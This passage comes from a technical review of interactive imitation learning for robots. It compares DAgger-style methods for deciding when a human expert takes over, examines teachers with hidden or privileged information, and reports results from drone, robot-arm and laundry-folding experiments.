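Retraining changes both the learner's errors and the networks' disagreement, so a threshold that worked in the first round may be wrong by the fifth. Menda and colleagues offered no method for choosing the threshold. Kelly and colleagues estimated it by recording the networks' disagreement each time the human expert took over and averaging the last quarter of the recordings, because those came from policies most like the final one.

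They tested this threshold in simulation by starting the final policy in similar states on either side of it. When the policy started above the threshold, collisions were 12 times as frequent and road departures 20 times as frequent. In HG-DAgger the person decides when to take over, so the threshold only predicted where the final policy was unsafe.

Familiar states can also be dangerous. A robot that often places a ring over a peg has many examples of the last few centimetres, but a small error there still ruins the attempt. Menda and colleagues list such bottlenecks as a weakness of their assumption that familiar states are safer.

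### What an interruption costs

Each time the learner requests help, the person must interrupt other work, spend time switching control and then drive for a while. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, modified SafeDAgger to make takeovers longer and less frequent. They applied a stricter test for returning control to the learner than for taking it away. On three simulated tasks, this reduced the number of switches by an average of 60 per cent.

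The same group's next method combines novelty with an estimate of risk. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure novelty by the variance among several networks, as in EnsembleDAgger. For risk, they train another network to estimate Q(s, a), the probability that the robot will eventually complete the task, with a discount for each step it takes. The robot requests help if

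variance > δ or 1 − Q(s, π(s)) > β.

It takes back control when its action is close to the person's and its estimated risk is below a stricter limit.

The discount makes slow progress look risky too. With a discount of 1 per cent per step, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has an estimated risk of 0.63.

The user sets a budget instead of choosing δ and β directly. For a budget of 1 per cent, each threshold is the level that only 1 per cent of previously visited states exceed. This makes the thresholds easier to update as the policy changes, but some states will exceed them however good the policy is. Each condition can also use the full budget on its own. In the main simulated task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent, together nearly twice the nominal budget.

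In that task, the robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. A person gave 30 demonstrations and then helped during 10,000 steps of training with each interactive method. The table gives takeovers and human actions per successful training episode, followed by the success rate when the trained robot worked alone in 100 tests.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
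| Cloning with extra demonstrations | – | – | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger had the highest success rate, but it also used by far the most human actions. People controlled the robot for about 42 per cent of the steps in these episodes, compared with 17 per cent for HG-DAgger, so some of the improvement may come from the additional expert data. Extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the version without novelty also used many human actions and had a success rate of only 49 per cent.

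Which method is less work depends on the cost of switching. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

number of takeovers × (switching delay + human actions per takeover).

If a switch takes as much time as L actions, the burden per episode is 3.89L + 19.8 for SafeDAgger and 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger is less work than SafeDAgger if L is above about 8. It is less work than HG-DAgger if L is above about 38, but the formula doesn't include the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching.

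A user study gives better evidence about attention. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. They played a card-matching memory game whenever no robot needed them, except with HG-DAgger, which doesn't request help, so they had to watch all three robots instead. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with both HG-DAgger and LazyDAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants also found 33 matching pairs with ThriftyDAgger, 21 with LazyDAgger and 18 with SafeDAgger. They reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger.

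The study measured how well people and robots worked together, so it provides no direct evidence about which method trains the best independent policy. In a physical test of independent policies, a surgical robot learned to wind a cable around four pegs. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger, 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger and none with behavioural cloning. The difference between ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be due to chance.

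### A learned stand-in for the person's decision

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that the learner's uncertainty is a poor guide to when a person would intervene. In one of their driving examples, the expert intervened when the car ahead turned suddenly, although the networks' proposals hardly varied. In another, the networks' proposals differed on a bend that the learner could already handle.

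Their method, AIM, trains a network to predict whether the expert would intervene. For each state in the expert's data, the training targets are

- −1 for the expert's own action
- +1 for the current learner's action, if its squared distance from the expert's action is more than ε.

As the learner improves, fewer of its actions receive the +1 target. A second training loss passes the scores back from later states to earlier ones, so the robot can request help before it makes a mistake. Removing this loss reduced the success rate in a driving simulator from 82 to 57 per cent.

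In AIM, the robot requests help when the score for its action exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the scores for 5 per cent of the learner's past states exceed it, and is recalculated as training continues. The person keeps control until the robot's action is within ε of theirs. AIM needs one extra value network but no ensemble of policies. An expert has to supervise two full rollouts and decide when to take over to collect the first examples.

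In the driving simulator, each method had a budget of 2,000 steps involving the expert. AIM succeeded on 82 per cent of attempts on new roads, compared with 84 per cent for the expert, 61 for HG-DAgger, 60 for EnsembleDAgger and 58 for ThriftyDAgger. On a grid-world task, AIM succeeded 63 per cent of the time using about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded 42 per cent of the time using 2,000.

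The comparison between AIM and HG-DAgger depends on what counts as expert work. Cai and colleagues counted every step the expert watched under HG-DAgger, treating a second of watching as equal to a second of driving. As a result, HG-DAgger received only about 900 expert labels, while AIM received 1,900. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger avoids this problem because both received about as many labels as AIM in the driving test.

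The expert in AIM's experiments was a trained network, not a person. In the initial supervised rollouts, it intervened whenever the learner's action differed from its own by more than a set amount, which is the same rule used to define AIM's training targets. The results show that AIM can learn this rule, but people may tolerate large differences on an empty road and step in over small ones near a pedestrian.

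### Watching the task instead of the policy

Thresholds go out of date because they depend on scores that change with the policy. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, avoid this by using a separate, fixed model to estimate how much of the task is complete. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a number from 0 to 1. The robot requests help in either of two situations:

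- **Progress drops.** Over the last 75 steps, the rank correlation between progress and time is below −0.9, and progress has fallen by at least 0.05 from its highest point.
- **Progress stalls.** Over the last 225 steps, the rank correlation is below 0.

Rank correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how consistently one quantity rises with another. A slow fall from 0.500 to 0.496 can have a correlation of −1, so the first rule also requires a minimum drop. Neither rule can apply until enough steps have passed to fill its window.

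The gate needs no training between rounds and no access to the policy's internal calculations, but it has to run a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Li and colleagues ran it at every step in simulation. On a real robot, they ran it at every fourth step, in the background while the robot kept moving.

Settings chosen on four simulated tasks were tested on two others to see whether one setting could work for several tasks. Compared with settings tuned on each new task, they changed failure-detection accuracy by −1.3 and +0.4 percentage points, and detection took 2 to 3 per cent longer at equal accuracy. Settings tuned on only one task transferred much less reliably.

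A later experiment on a real robot arm used the same settings and a human expert, who kept control until the end of the episode after each request. The table shows success rates without help, before training and after two rounds, from 20 attempts each. Diff-DAgger, another comparison method, requests help when a diffusion policy proposes an action for which its training loss is high.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
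|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Over all four tasks, the Reward-DAgger policies succeeded in 51 of 80 attempts, compared with 44 for Diff-DAgger, 42 for ThriftyDAgger and 39 before training. Reward-DAgger's improvement was consistent across tasks, but its lead over the other methods could be partly due to chance.

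Li and colleagues also calculated a return on human effort, which divides the success rate of the robot and expert together by 1 plus the fraction of episodes in which the expert helps. If the two always succeed and the expert helps in half the episodes, the score is 0.67. Reward-DAgger had the highest score in most of the real-robot comparisons. In these tests, however, an episode counted as a success if a person judged that the expert could still have rescued it, even if the expert didn't do so.

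This judgement matters because Reward-DAgger requests help only after visible signs of failure. A robot may miss a grasp repeatedly for several seconds before the stall rule applies, which does little harm if the object is a block. If the robot drops a glass, the decline in task progress triggers a request only after the glass has broken.

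## Teachers who know more than the learner can see

Takeovers and requests for help change which states the expert labels but add nothing to the learner's input. If the expert acts on information missing from that input, identical inputs come with different labels, and collecting more labels doesn't resolve the conflict.

### Two doors

Suppose a room has two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a penalty of 1, and a coin toss before each run decides which is which. The learner can open a door straight away, or first look through a window, which lowers its reward by 0.1. The teacher already knows which door is safe and opens it at once, so it always gets a reward of 1.

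At the start of a run, the learner's input is always the same, but half the teacher's labels are "left" and half are "right". A learner trained on these labels opens a door at random and earns 0 on average. Looking first would earn 0.9, but the teacher never needs to look, so "look" never appears as a label.

DAgger doesn't help, because the coin toss doesn't depend on who is acting, so the labels on the learner's own runs are split in the same way. If the learner happened to look, the teacher's next label would teach it how to use what it saw, but not that looking was worthwhile. The training loss is even lower for guessing than for looking, because a policy that looks first disagrees with the teacher once in every run, while one that guesses disagrees in only half of them.

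The 2011 guarantee still holds in this example. The wrong door is worse than the right one by 2, so μ = 2, and a guess is wrong half the time. For a single decision, the guarantee allows the learner to fall short of the teacher by 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly what guessing loses. But the guarantee compares the learner with a teacher the learner can't match, not with the best policy available to the learner, which loses only 0.1.

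Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the copied one the imitation gap. They proved that a learner able to represent any policy based on its observations ends up with

π_copy(a | o) = the average of π_teacher(a | s) over all states s that produce observation o.

If the action is a steering angle and the loss is squared error, the learner outputs the average of the teacher's angles, which would steer a robot into the wall between the doors.

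The gap can also appear without a separate action for looking. In another of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the learner starts in the middle. Say the ends are 10 squares away and the learner can see one square ahead. The best plan is to walk toward one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The teacher knows where the goal is, so if labels come evenly from all positions, the learner moves left or right at random until it sees an end. On average, it takes 81 steps to see an end and another 10 to reach the goal.

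AggreVaTe's cost labels would solve the two-door problem, but partly by luck. AggreVaTe computes them as if the teacher took over after the learner's first action. Looking then earns 0.9, because the teacher then opens the safe door, while opening the left door earns 0 on average. But if the learner could also wait for a step with a penalty of 0.05, waiting would appear to earn 0.95, so the learner would wait at every step and never look.

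### Hidden information, copied cues and covariate shift

Hidden information is easy to confuse with two other problems, because all three can produce a policy that scores well on recordings but fails in use. In ordinary covariate shift, the learner's input contains everything it needs, but the recordings lack examples of the states it reaches. In the other problem, the input contains the right information along with a misleading cue.

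de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a camera that can see both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the learner may brake only when the light is on. Copying the previous action causes the same trouble. If the expert switches between braking and accelerating once in 100 steps, a policy that always repeats the last action agrees with 99 per cent of the recorded labels, but never switches when it drives.

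De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the learner's input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. The resulting policies had almost no error on held-out recordings, but they got less reward than policies without the extra input, or needed many more demonstrations to do as well. They also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in a video game. Giving the learner the car's recent path improved its predictions of the expert's actions, but collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5 and human interventions from 1.3 to 2.9.

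*Feedback in Imitation Learning* disputes the causal explanation. In these tests the learner's input included everything that influenced the expert, so cloning would find the right policy given unlimited demonstrations of every situation. The paper therefore treats the failure as covariate shift, made worse by a cue that depends on the learner's last action. On this view, relabelling should correct the failure, because the learner's rollouts include moments when the light is on and the expert would accelerate.

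The results from de Haan and colleagues support this. DAgger learned both control tasks despite the misleading input, but it needed hundreds of queries on the easier task and tens of thousands on the other. Their own method needed far fewer queries. It trains one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, queries the expert on states where the resulting policies disagree most, and keeps the set of visible inputs whose policy best matches the expert's answers. In the Atari games, these queries were ineffective, and choosing among the policies by total reward worked better.

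Hidden information is different, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* accepts that it causes poor performance even with unlimited data. The paper sorts tasks into three regimes:

- **Easy:** the policy class contains the expert's policy, so enough demonstrations are sufficient.
- **Intermediate:** the learner can't match the expert, but the expert sometimes visits every state the learner reaches. If no state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert, cloning adds at most the smaller of TCμε and T²ε to the cost. A simulator can correct for the mismatch without further questions to the expert.
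- **Hard:** the learner can't match the expert and reaches states the expert never visits, so it has to ask.

When the expert relies on information the learner can't see, the easy regime doesn't apply. In the hard regime, labeling the learner's states still gives DAgger's better bound, but the ε in that bound can't fall below the error caused by the missing information.

| Problem | More demonstrations | Expert labels on the learner's states |
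|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Help if the expert also visits those states | Correct it |
| Misleading cue | Help if they show the cue being wrong | Correct it, sometimes slowly |
| Hidden information | Leave the conflict in place | Teach the right average, but not how to find out more |

### When the learner can work it out from experience

Sometimes a learner with memory can infer the hidden information from what has happened so far in the rollout. But memory creates a new difficulty for cloning. From the recordings, a cloned policy learns to use the expert's past actions as evidence of what the expert knew. When it acts on its own, it uses its own past actions the same way, even though it chose them without that knowledge.

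In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion and illustrate it with a prize hidden in one of two boxes. A model trained on recordings of someone who knows where the prize is learns that the chosen box always contains it. When the model picks a box at random, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

Feedback from the environment doesn't always correct the mistake. In their second example, a gambler chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best and chooses it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the learner tries machine 3 first and wins nothing. The evidence for machine 3 being the best, compared with any one other machine, is then

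- 0.25 to 0.75 if the learner considers only the result;
- 0.6 × 0.25 to 0.1 × 0.75, or 2 to 1, if it also treats its own choice as the expert's.

The correct calculation lowers the probability that machine 3 is best from 20 to about 8 per cent. The mistaken one raises it to 33 per cent, and doubles the odds in machine 3's favour after each further loss on it. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 choices for each calculation. Two of the three learners using the mistaken calculation settled on a wrong machine, while all three using the correct one were choosing the best machine by the end.

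Labels on the learner's own rollouts correct this error. Machine 3 is the best machine in only about 8 per cent of the rollouts where the learner tried it and lost, and the expert's labels reflect that. A learner trained on these rollouts therefore learns what a loss means when it chose the machine itself. Ortega and colleagues point out that this reason for asking the expert differs from DAgger's original one. A learner that can predict the expert exactly has little need for DAgger when there is no hidden information, but hidden information causes an error in cloning that a more flexible model or more demonstrations cannot remove.

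*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studied a similar five-machine problem at many noise levels, using exact probability calculations instead of trained networks. Over 2,000 choices, the learner that discounted its own actions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The cloning version matched the expert only at some noise levels, and a slight change in noise could make it repeat its first choice indefinitely, which was right one time in five. Cloning was more reliable when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's past choices were then weaker evidence.

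They also proved a more general result for long rollouts. As T grows, the average shortfall per step for a method like DAgger is at most μ times the error that remains late in the rollout. The bound for cloning instead adds up the errors from all steps, including the early ones when the learner could only guess, and on some tasks that bound can't be improved.

The result requires that experience eventually reveals the hidden information and that early mistakes are easy to correct. Both conditions hold for the slot machines, where every choice provides information and a loss has no lasting effect. The two-door problem doesn't meet the second condition because the first wrong guess ends the run.

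Swamy and colleagues then trained networks to control two simulated robots that had to run at a hidden target speed. On one robot, the learner saw only whether it was above or below the target. On the other, the learner learned the target after 200 steps. Adding the last five steps to the input made cloning worse on average but caused no sharp decline for DAgger. Given enough time in a rollout, it also made DAgger's predictions of the expert's actions more accurate, though with no clear gain in reward. The averages come from only four runs.

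### Teachers with a full view of the simulator

Engineers often give a teacher extra information deliberately. A simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so they can train a teacher on this full state by reinforcement learning. They then use DAgger to train a student that sees only camera images or other sensor readings, and they deploy only the student.

This method, called privileged-teacher distillation, separates learning to act from learning to see. *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) trained a driving teacher that was given the road layout and the position of every other road user, then used it to train a student that had only camera images. The student was the first system to complete every task in the original benchmark for CARLA, a driving simulator, and committed about a tenth as many infractions as the best earlier system. The object-retrieval study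 described earlier used the same kind of teacher.

Engineers have used the method for legged robots too. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) examined when it works, using a simulated two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The teachers received the full state, while the students received only the last three observations. For comparison, they trained policies by reinforcement learning on the same limited input as the students.

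Their theory measures how uncertain the student must be about the true state. The decodability error at each step is the average amount by which the probability of the most likely state, given everything observed so far, falls short of 1. If the student makes the best use of its observations and the total reward is at most 1, its loss compared with the teacher is at most twice the sum of these errors. Over T = 100 steps, an error of 0.001 per step limits the loss to 0.2, while an error of 0.01 gives an uninformative bound of 2.

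Randomness in the robot's movements keeps creating new uncertainty about where the robot is. Without it, a student can often work out the robot's position by combining earlier observations. In Song and colleagues' experiments, distillation became less competitive with reinforcement learning as motor noise increased.

They also found that the best teacher isn't always the one trained for the student's exact environment. Training the teacher with extra motor noise could improve the student and make the teacher's actions easier to predict. One likely reason is that such a teacher acts more similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses two of those states makes a smaller mistake.

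### Changing the teacher or using rewards

Instead of altering the teacher indirectly by adding motor noise, researchers can train it to behave in a way that is useful to copy. *Informed POMDP* (2023) describes this as constraining the expert so that imitating it gives the best policy available under the learner's limited view. In the two-door problem, such a teacher would look through the window even though it already knew the answer.

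Warrington and colleagues' Asymmetric DAgger (A2D) trains the teacher and student together for this purpose. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that this requires a teacher that training can modify. A2D therefore can't be used when the teacher is a person or a fixed planning program.

It also helps to choose a teacher whose view is close to the student's. Weihs and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional version of the corridor task by varying how far the teacher and student could see. Students did almost as well as possible when both could see equally far, but much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther.

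If the teacher can't change, the learner can use rewards where copying fails. The method from Weihs and colleagues, ADVISOR, trains a second output of the student's network purely by imitation. Where this output still can't predict the teacher, information is probably missing. ADVISOR gives imitation a weight of

w = e^(−αd)

and reward-based learning a weight of 1 − w, where d measures how far the second output is from the teacher's choice and α is a setting. At the start of the two-door problem the second output gives each door a probability of 0.5, so d = ln 2. With α = 4, imitation gets a weight of about 0.06, and the learner can find out by trial and error that looking pays. Once it has looked, the second output can learn to predict the teacher perfectly, and the weight of imitation rises towards 1.

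In a harder version of the door problem, the safe choice is a door that opens with a long code and gives a reward of 1. The other doors need no code, but one hides a reward of 2 and the rest a penalty of 2, and only the teacher knows which is which. ADVISOR earned 1, reward-based learning earned 0, standard combinations of imitation and reward-based learning earned −0.17, and imitation methods, including DAgger, earned −0.59. Copying the teacher first and switching to rewards later fails because by then the learner has stopped trying the door with the code.

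Weihs and colleagues designed that task to expose the gap, so their tests in realistic indoor simulators are more informative about ordinary problems. The table gives success rates at the end of training.

| Method | Reach a given position | Find a given object |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation only | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Fixed mixture | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 88.2% | 29.9% |

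The learner had to search for the object, while the teacher followed the shortest path to it without searching. Imitation did worst on this task. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR's success rate was about twice that of the reward-only method, but it finished slightly behind.

Privileged information can also help to evaluate actions instead of choosing them. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), the policy receives images, while a separate network gets the full state and estimates how much reward will follow. A DAgger student with a full-state teacher learned faster than this policy at first, but levelled off at a lower reward. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses a related method for robots that have to look around. Extra sensors, available only during training, help estimate how much better an action was than the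 policy's usual behaviour, and the policy learns more from the better actions. An action that reveals useful information can get credit this way even if no teacher would have chosen it.

### When the missing information is in the expert's memory

An expert who sees exactly what the learner sees may still know more, because the expert remembers what happened earlier. Many robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, while a human demonstrator also remembers how long they have paused and what they have already tried. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether takeover corrections can make up for this difference.

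In simulation, the robot had to pick up a table leg, insert it into a table top and screw it in. The policy took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, then executed between 1 and 15 of them before observing again. This is the action chunking described earlier, which is often explained as a way to reduce compounding error. If that were the main reason it works, corrections should make chunking less necessary and should especially help policies that observe at every step.

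One experiment compared two scripted experts. The first chose each action from the current and previous states alone, so the policy had all the information it needed. The second also followed plans hidden from the policy, with pauses of up to 16 steps and up to three repeated attempts to align the leg, to imitate human habits. Policies trained on the first expert did best when they observed the state after every action. Policies trained on the second, like those trained on human demonstrations, did best when they observed it less often.

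Each policy started with 200 demonstrations and went through three rounds of a semi-automatic version of HG-DAgger. Each round, the researchers collected 50 failed rollouts, and a person marked when each began to go wrong. The simulator returned to that moment, and the scripted expert completed the task from there. Each round added 40 of these corrections to the training data. The researchers repeated this process for five settings of how often the policy looked, so the person had to mark 1,500 failures across both experts.

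The corrections mostly fixed basic errors such as missed insertions and failures to screw in the leg. But policies trained on the expert with memory still got stuck, repeatedly aligning the leg or not moving at all. The best number of actions between observations didn't noticeably change for these policies and fell only slightly for the others.

This follows from the averaging formula. Suppose the expert holds the leg still, choosing "wait" nine times and then "insert". The frames look the same throughout, so a policy that copies the expert's average behaviour inserts with probability 0.1 at each step and has about a 4 per cent chance of still waiting after 30 steps. A policy that always takes the most likely action would wait forever. Zeng and colleagues found that a policy that repeated a cycle once was likely to repeat it many times. Corrections from the same expert contain similar pauses,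 so they don't remove the ambiguity and may reinforce it.

Carrying out several actions per observation helps the policy get through the pause without deciding again, but it also slows the policy's reaction when something slips. A longer memory avoids this trade-off. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with memory, policies that observed frequently and saw 12 to 20 frames succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best two-frame policy, which carried out six actions between observations.

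The difference was larger on two physical tasks, shaking a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight bag. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

| Frames seen | Pill, 2 actions per look | Pill, 8 actions | Slip, 2 actions per look | Slip, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

The best eight-frame policy beat the best two-frame policy by three successes on the first task and one on the second, but these differences could be due to chance. The reversal in the best observation frequency is better supported because it appeared on both tasks and in simulation.

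The finding about corrections is less general. It comes from one simulated task, three rounds and an expert whose habits the researchers designed. They judged which failures remained by watching the rollouts. An expert who inserted the leg as soon as the robot stalled would also provide different labels, much like an adapted teacher.

More memory can also hurt performance. Success fell at 12 frames on both physical tasks, and longer histories made performance much worse in one simulated pushing task, where Zeng and colleagues suspect causal confusion. Swamy and colleagues' results suggest that labels on the learner's own rollouts would help in such cases, but the furniture experiment used corrections only with two-frame policies.

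## Reports from physical robots

### A quadrotor in the forest

In an early hardware test of DAgger, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) trained a small quadrotor to fly between trees. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* describes the aircraft as a 420-gram commercial drone with one forward-facing camera. It flew at a fixed forward speed and height, and the policy chose only how fast to move left or right. Software reduced each image to about 6,000 measurements of edges, texture and motion. The linear policy took a weighted sum of these and a few other inputs, such as recent commands and sideways drift.

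The pilot flew in the first round and labelled the drone's own flights in the next two. The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but found it hard to judge how sharply and tended to turn too hard. The drone could also swerve faster than the pilot could react. The researchers therefore let the pilot label recordings played at a third of normal speed, with a line on the image showing roughly where each command would take the drone. A kilometre of flight at 1 metre per second lasts about 17 minutes, so labelling all of it this way would take about 50 minutes.

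The pilot could also take over or force an emergency landing, so the data lacked many of the states just before a crash. Ross and colleagues argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

Indoors, with 11 arrangements of artificial trees, the drone needed no help after three rounds. The researchers then trained and tested it in a park and in a dense forest.

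| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | one per 12 × 12 m | one per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Test flights of the final policy | 800 m | 400 m |
| Average distance per failure | 50 m | 40 m |
| The same, ignoring foliage and obstacles outside the camera's view | 120 m | 120 m |
| Pilot | over 220 m without hitting a tree | 80 m per failure |

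After the first round, the drone sometimes flew into large trees in the middle of the image, but by the third it rarely did. In the park, 32 per cent of failures involved branches, leaves or other obstacles that were hard to see, which the pilot also had trouble distinguishing from the background. Another 29 per cent involved obstacles outside the camera's view. Typically, the drone turned away from one tree, saw another and swung back sideways into the first. More labels could do little about this because the policy, unlike a pilot, had no memory of earlier images.

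In the dense forest, the drone hit more trees after the second round than after the first, then improved considerably. These figures are imprecise because they rest on few failures. An average of 40 metres between failures in a 400-metre test means about ten failures, and if these were independent, the true average could plausibly lie between 22 and 83 metres. The researchers did not train a policy on an equal distance flown by the pilot for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

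### Nudging the robot without stopping it

When a person takes over a robot arm, its motion can change abruptly, and a policy trained on the recording may copy the jerk. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) let the person correct the robot while its policy keeps running. The person pushes a handle on the arm, and the arm gives way a little. A computer records the difference between the movement the policy commanded and the corrected one.

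A small additional network, called a residual policy, learns to predict this difference, and the robot adds the network's output to the action of the original policy, which doesn't change. The residual policy also receives force measurements, which the original policy lacks, and can set how hard the arm pushes. Where the person made no correction, the training label is zero, so the residual policy also learns when to leave the original action unchanged.

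The researchers tested this on two tasks that require careful contact. In one, the robot slid its fingers under a book lying on a shelf, tipped it up and pushed it upright. In the other, it stretched a thin belt over two pulleys. The original policies were trained on 150 demonstrations, and each correction method added 50 episodes. The table gives success rates from 20 trials per policy. For retraining and fine-tuning, the rates are averaged over the different kinds of correction data.

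| Policy | Book | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 20% |
| Residual with force, trained on nudges | 100% | 70% |
| Residual with force, trained on takeovers | 55% | 40% |
| Best policy without force | 55% | 50% |
| Retrained from scratch on old and new data | 38% | 25% |
| Fine-tuned on new data only | 10% | 5% |

In their published abstract, Xu and colleagues report a gain of over 60 per cent on these tasks, slightly more than the 60 and 50 points in the table. They report a gain of 64 per cent over all four tasks, which include cable routing and gear insertion.

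Retraining changed little because the old demonstrations dominated the data. If corrections took up a sixth of each new episode, they would make up only about 4 per cent of the combined data. Giving the corrections extra weight, as Zhu and colleagues did with their robot hands, might have helped. Fine-tuning used only the new episodes, which differed from the demonstrations the policy had learned from, and the robot's movements became unstable. It often aimed too high above the book or drifted away from the pulleys.

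Much of the gain depended on force. On the book task, the best policy without it improved on the original by only 15 points. The robot has to press the book firmly against the shelf wall at the end, and the original policy could not sense whether it was doing so. The figures may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried the residual policy with and without the original policy's action as an input and reported the better version for each task. The other version scored 75 per cent on books and 25 per cent on belts.

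The most successful version ran the loop only once. On the book task, one residual policy trained on all 50 correction episodes at once, while another trained on 20 and then updated after every 10 more. With repeated updates, the person had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every test. The policy with a single update succeeded every time, although it had no labels from states that the corrected robot reached. For this kind of small added network, the instability from repeated updates outweighed any benefit from fresher data.

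### Takeovers for folding laundry

Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeMaVLA*, trained one on about 5,000 hours of demonstrations with two-armed robots, then on 37 hours of folding data that combined demonstrations with corrections collected through HG-DAgger.

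In each test, someone dropped a garment into a basket, and the robot had five minutes to pick it up, spread it out and fold it. DeMaVLA succeeded in 74 of 80 attempts, compared with 61 for π0, an earlier model that the researchers adapted to the same tasks. DeMaVLA folded towels in all 20 attempts and π0 in 11, which accounts for nine of the 13 extra successes. On shirts and skirts, DeMaVLA succeeded once more than π0 but took longer on average.

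These tests don't measure the effect of the corrections, because the two models also differed in design and earlier training. Su and colleagues isolated the effect of the earlier training. With the same shirt data, success rose from 55 per cent after 500 hours of general demonstrations to 70 per cent after 2,500 hours and 100 per cent after 5,000. That 45-point gain is larger than the 16-point difference between DeMaVLA and π0.

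The data needed fell from 21.9 hours for shirts, the first garment, to 3.0 hours for towels, the last. The researchers attribute this to skills carrying over between garments. That is plausible, but they did not vary the order, and a towel has a simpler shape than a shirt.

### Learning from when people intervene

Training a policy only to copy corrections does not reward it for doing better than the person who gave them. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision, and whose correction teaches the car only to brake late.

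RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) learns from when a person intervenes. It gives a reward of −1 to the action just before the person intervenes and 0 to every other action, then applies reinforcement learning to all the recorded steps. The person's actions remain in the data as examples, but the policy can choose others. This works if people reliably notice mistakes, even if they correct them badly.

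Simulations separated these two abilities by using one program to supply the corrections and another to decide when to intervene. The second program could be a much better judge, and it usually intervened when the learner's action was clearly worse than the correction. The table shows scores on a two-legged walker, where a reference expert scores 100.

| Score of the program giving corrections | RLIF, judged timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
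|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

When the corrections were poor, almost all of the benefit came from when the expert intervened. With good corrections, random timing worked nearly as well, even though the reward then carried no information about the quality of the learner's actions, so the useful information must have come mainly from the corrections. HG-DAgger also did well with good corrections and random timing, scoring 113 when the expert intervened with a probability of 85 per cent at each step, but the same setup scored only 20 with the poorest corrections.

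RLIF could exceed the program that corrected it because it also learned from a better judge. The theory makes the same distinction. Let D_expert and D_judge be how far the correcting policy and the judge's reference policy fall short of the best possible one. The learner's shortfall is then at most

min(D_expert, D_judge) + δε/(1 − γ),

where δ is how much worse than the correction an action has to be before the judge objects, ε is the learner's rate of disagreement with these policies on its own states, and γ is the discount on later rewards. In DAgger's bound, D_expert replaces the minimum. Suppose D_expert is 30, D_judge is 5, δ is 0.2, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The bound is 7 for RLIF and 32 for DAgger. If the judge is no better than the expert, the advantage disappears, and in the simulations less accurate judges did lead to worse policies.

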